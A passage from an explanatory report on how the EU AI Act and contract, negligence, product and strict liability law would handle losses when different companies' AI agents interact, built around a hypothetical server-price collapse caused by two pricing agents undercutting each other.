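| Provider of an AI system | The firm that built the purchasing agent | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI. If the system is high-risk, also manage its risks, make it keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that it meets the Act's requirements. |
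| Deployer | The buyer's company | If the system is high-risk, follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. |

If the buyer's company puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes one, it takes on the provider's duties.

Most of these duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, exam grading and deciding whether a person gets a loan, and also covers AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. An agent that assesses individuals' loan applications would normally be on the list, but one that buys servers is not. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines in May on how to classify systems.

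The dates changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates for the transparency rules, the latest prohibitions and the listed high-risk uses. The full sequence is:

| Date | What applies |
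|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, for example on AI that manipulates people in harmful ways |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and a duty to mark AI-generated content from older systems |
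| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the model's developer therefore has the most demanding duties that the Commission can enforce. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, require changes, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the rules for systems and deployers won't apply for another year, and most will never apply to the purchasing agent.

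### How a standard helps a firm comply

The Act sets requirements in broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

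A firm may ignore the standard, but it then has to show by other means that it complies with the law. Authorities can rebut the presumption with evidence that a system breaks the rules. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so following a standard on record-keeping doesn't help a firm prove that its system is accurate. Neither certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described earlier, nor passing the A2A tests brings this presumption.

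The harmonised standards came late, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Legislators had set the deadline before anyone had specified in detail what firms would have to do.

### What the Act covers between two agents

No provision of the AI Act makes anyone responsible for the joint result when agents of different operators interact. The two closest provisions apply to high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors in their surroundings, including errors from interaction with people or other systems, and their technical documentation must describe how they can interact with other AI systems. Both requirements apply to each product separately, so the provider of a loan agent would have to prepare for bad input from another bank's agent, but the two banks would not have to test their agents together or tell each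 other about changes.

The transparency rules require a provider to design a system so that people know they are talking to AI. An agent that talks only to other machines is exempt, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to stop people from being fooled, but it means the rules don't help a seller find out whether an order came from an agent, and if so, whose.

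Ruan (2026) argues in *Governance by Design* that the AI Act and similar frameworks are broadly adequate for agents inside one company but not for agents that meet across the internet. Ruan adds that even if everyone followed five of the main frameworks at once, nothing would coordinate them. The argument rests on a sociological theory of what every society needs, which may not apply to agents. However, the narrower point about the Act fits its text. Reid and colleagues also conclude that some failures between different organisations' agents are beyond any one organisation's control.

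### Rules outside the EU

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before using it, make named people accountable, build in technical controls and help users act responsibly. It addresses agents more directly than the AI Act does, but it is voluntary. The security agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have also issued voluntary guidance on agentic AI, mainly about keeping agents secure. A company faces no penalty just for ignoring either set of advice, although a court could treat the advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

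| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it does about other companies' agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties still to come | Requires high-risk systems to cope with interaction |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | Advises each organisation on its own agents |
| Five Eyes guidance | Voluntary | Advises each organisation on security |
| China's rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI content | Binding | Regulate what a service offers the public |
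| US federal law | General laws bind; NIST's agent standards are voluntary | Covers hacking and electronic contracts |
| US state law | Binding, but differs by state | Covers contracts, liability and some uses of AI |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Not yet written |

China's binding rules on generative AI services date from 2023, and its rules on labelling AI-generated content date from 2025. Both can apply to an agent that a company offers to the public, but regulators designed them for services that produce text and images, not for agents that trade with each other.

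*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) found that no US federal law applied to systems such as language models and agents. This is true only of laws written specifically for AI, since Amazon's case shows that older federal laws also apply to agents. The paper also describes a patchwork of state laws. In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad AI law for private companies, which would require developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination, but the state then delayed the law and began to rework it.

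Older laws, such as US competition law, also leave gaps. Competition law generally punishes rivals for agreeing on prices, not for watching each other's prices and acting on them. If the two sellers' agents keep server prices high without communicating, as the pricing agents did in experiments, buyers may have no claim against anyone.

In November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office. The compact is currently a proposal and is not binding.

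### A price collapse that no single agent caused

Since regulators mostly look at one agent at a time, liability law decides who pays for a joint failure. Suppose both sellers' agents have passed every test and hold valid certificates. The second seller's agent cuts its price by 5%. The first seller's agent takes this as a sign that newer servers are coming and old ones are losing value, so it undercuts the new price by 5%. The second agent draws the same conclusion from that cut, and so on. After 30 cuts, the price has fallen from $9,200 to about $1,975 (9,200 × 0.95³⁰), though no single change exceeded the marketplace's 10% limit.

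Twenty purchasing agents, including ours, then buy two servers each at $1,975 per server from the first seller, which had paid $8,000 for each one. The seller loses 40 × (8,000 − 1,975) = $241,000. It could try to cancel the sales, or claim the money from the second seller, the firms that built the agents or the marketplace.

### Whether the sales are binding

The sales are probably valid contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The first seller could argue that the price was a mistake, but courts usually release a party from its own mistake only if the other side knew or should have known about it. A court would then have to decide what a company "knows" when its agent does the buying.

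In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to reverse trades made by computer programs. After a fault on the exchange, the programs had swapped currencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades the next day. Because the programs always did the same thing in the same conditions, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code. They found that the programmer hadn't been planning to profit from a mistake.

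This approach works less well for the purchasing agent. Its developer never decided how it should react to a server priced at $1,975, and the employee who sent the agent was asleep. The agent's log might contain the sentence "this price is probably an error". Courts haven't settled whether that would mean the buyer's company knew of the error, or whether a company should be better off using an agent that never logs such statements.

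A company can't avoid responsibility for its agent's actions by treating the agent as a separate party. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The marketplace can avoid most of this uncertainty through its terms, which could, for instance, cancel any sale at less than half the previous day's average price. Stock exchanges have similar rules for clearly mistaken trades. But contracts only help between parties that have signed them, and only for risks that somebody foresaw. The first seller's contract with the firm that built its agent probably also caps what that firm has to pay.

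### What the seller would have to prove in negligence

The two sellers have no contract with each other, so the first would have to sue the second for negligence. It would need to show that the second seller owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The duty is doubtful, because many courts don't let strangers recover financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage.

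Meeting a standard helps the second seller but doesn't prove it was careful. In a US case from 1932, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about on a working radio. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise decide that a careful seller gives its agent a minimum price, whatever the certificate requires. This would hurt the first seller too, since it hadn't set a minimum price either.

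Foreseeability depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course. Nobody could have predicted that these two agents would talk the price down to $1,975 on this particular night, but pricing programs have been known to drive each other to absurd prices since at least 2011. A company that knows its agent is unpredictable also can't easily argue that it couldn't have foreseen strange behaviour.

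It is harder to say how much care was reasonable. The judge in the tugboat case later suggested a formula: a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the loss times its size. Suppose it would have cost $5,000 to test the two agents together. With a loss of $241,000, skipping the test was negligent if the collapse it would have prevented had a probability above about 2.1% (5,000 / 241,000). Nobody knows that probability. Even 100 clean runs of the agents together would be consistent with any failure rate up to about 3%, so they couldn't show whether it was above 2.1%.

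The claim has the same weakness on causation. The first seller would have to show that it would probably have avoided the loss if the second seller had used a more careful agent. Suppose prices collapse on 8% of such nights with the second seller's agent and on 5% with an ordinary one. Five of every eight collapses would have happened anyway, so the chance that the agent caused a particular collapse is 3/8, or 37.5%. A court that requires proof "more likely than not" would reject the claim, even though the agent raised the risk by 60%. The claim could succeed on such figures alone only if the agent more than doubled the risk.

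Estimating those percentages would take hundreds of simulated nights with both agents, and the second seller keeps its agent private. A court can order the seller to hand over records, but these cover only the night in question and may be scattered across several companies' systems. The legal data company HaystackID sees the same problem of scattered records in the Amazon case.

The usual test of causation can fail when many agents are involved. Suppose a small seller's website can handle 5,000 requests a minute, and 100 companies' agents each send 60, crashing the site with a total of 6,000. If any one agent had sent nothing, the site would still have received 5,940 requests and crashed, so each company can truthfully say that its agent made no difference. Some courts deal with similar cases, such as pollution from many factories, by asking whether each party's share was substantial or by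 dividing the damages. To do either here, a court would need to know who sent the requests.

Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability in California by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or that the harm was unforeseeable. Unpredictable agents make causation and foreseeability the hardest points to prove.

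### Why product liability gives the seller little help

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, includes software and AI. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. If technical complexity makes a case too hard for the injured person to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once that person has shown it to be likely.

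These rules address several of the problems above, but they don't help the first seller. The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A family whose agent let another agent delete its photos could have a claim. A business that lost $241,000 on servers could not, and neither could a consumer who only overpaid.

US courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and they usually leave purely financial losses to contract law. The seller would also have to identify which agent was defective. Both might behave sensibly with every other rival on the marketplace and go wrong only with each other.

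### Making operators pay without proof of fault

One response is to make operators strictly liable, so that whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The European Parliament proposed this for high-risk AI in 2020. The Commission instead proposed a weaker directive in 2022, which would still have required claimants to prove fault but made it easier for them to get evidence and show causation. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after governments and the Parliament failed to agree.

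The best argument for strict liability is that courts don't have to work out what reasonable care means for a system that nobody can predict. If operators bear the expected loss *P* × *L*, they have a reason to take every precaution that costs less than it saves, including ones that no judge would think of. They can also decide not to use an agent overnight, or at all, a choice that courts rarely examine in negligence cases. And they can buy insurance, which a website owner can't easily do against agents they have never heard of.

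Opponents reply that operators would have to pay for things they can't control. The second seller had no way to inspect the first seller's agent. Small companies might stop using agents while large ones continue. Insurers would struggle to set premiums because one update to a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Strict liability might also make victims careless. If the second seller always has to pay, the first has less reason to set a minimum price, so the rule would need to reduce compensation for anyone who contributed to their own loss.

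A more basic problem is that strict liability removes the need to prove fault but not the need to prove causation. In the price collapse, both sellers are operators, both agents caused the loss, and one operator is also the victim. A rule that "the operator pays" doesn't determine which one. Legislators would have to add a way to divide the loss, such as equal shares or shares based on each agent's number of price cuts.

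The case for strict liability is therefore much stronger when the victim is an outsider, such as the small seller whose website crashed. That seller had no agent involved, agreed to nothing and could have prevented the crash only by shutting out visitors. If each of the 100 companies paid 1% of the seller's loss, nobody would have to prove that the crash wouldn't have happened without a particular agent. The two sellers on the marketplace, by contrast, both chose to let agents set their prices, and they can agree in advance on how to share losses. The marketplace could write such a rule into its terms now and pay claims from the deposits it already holds.
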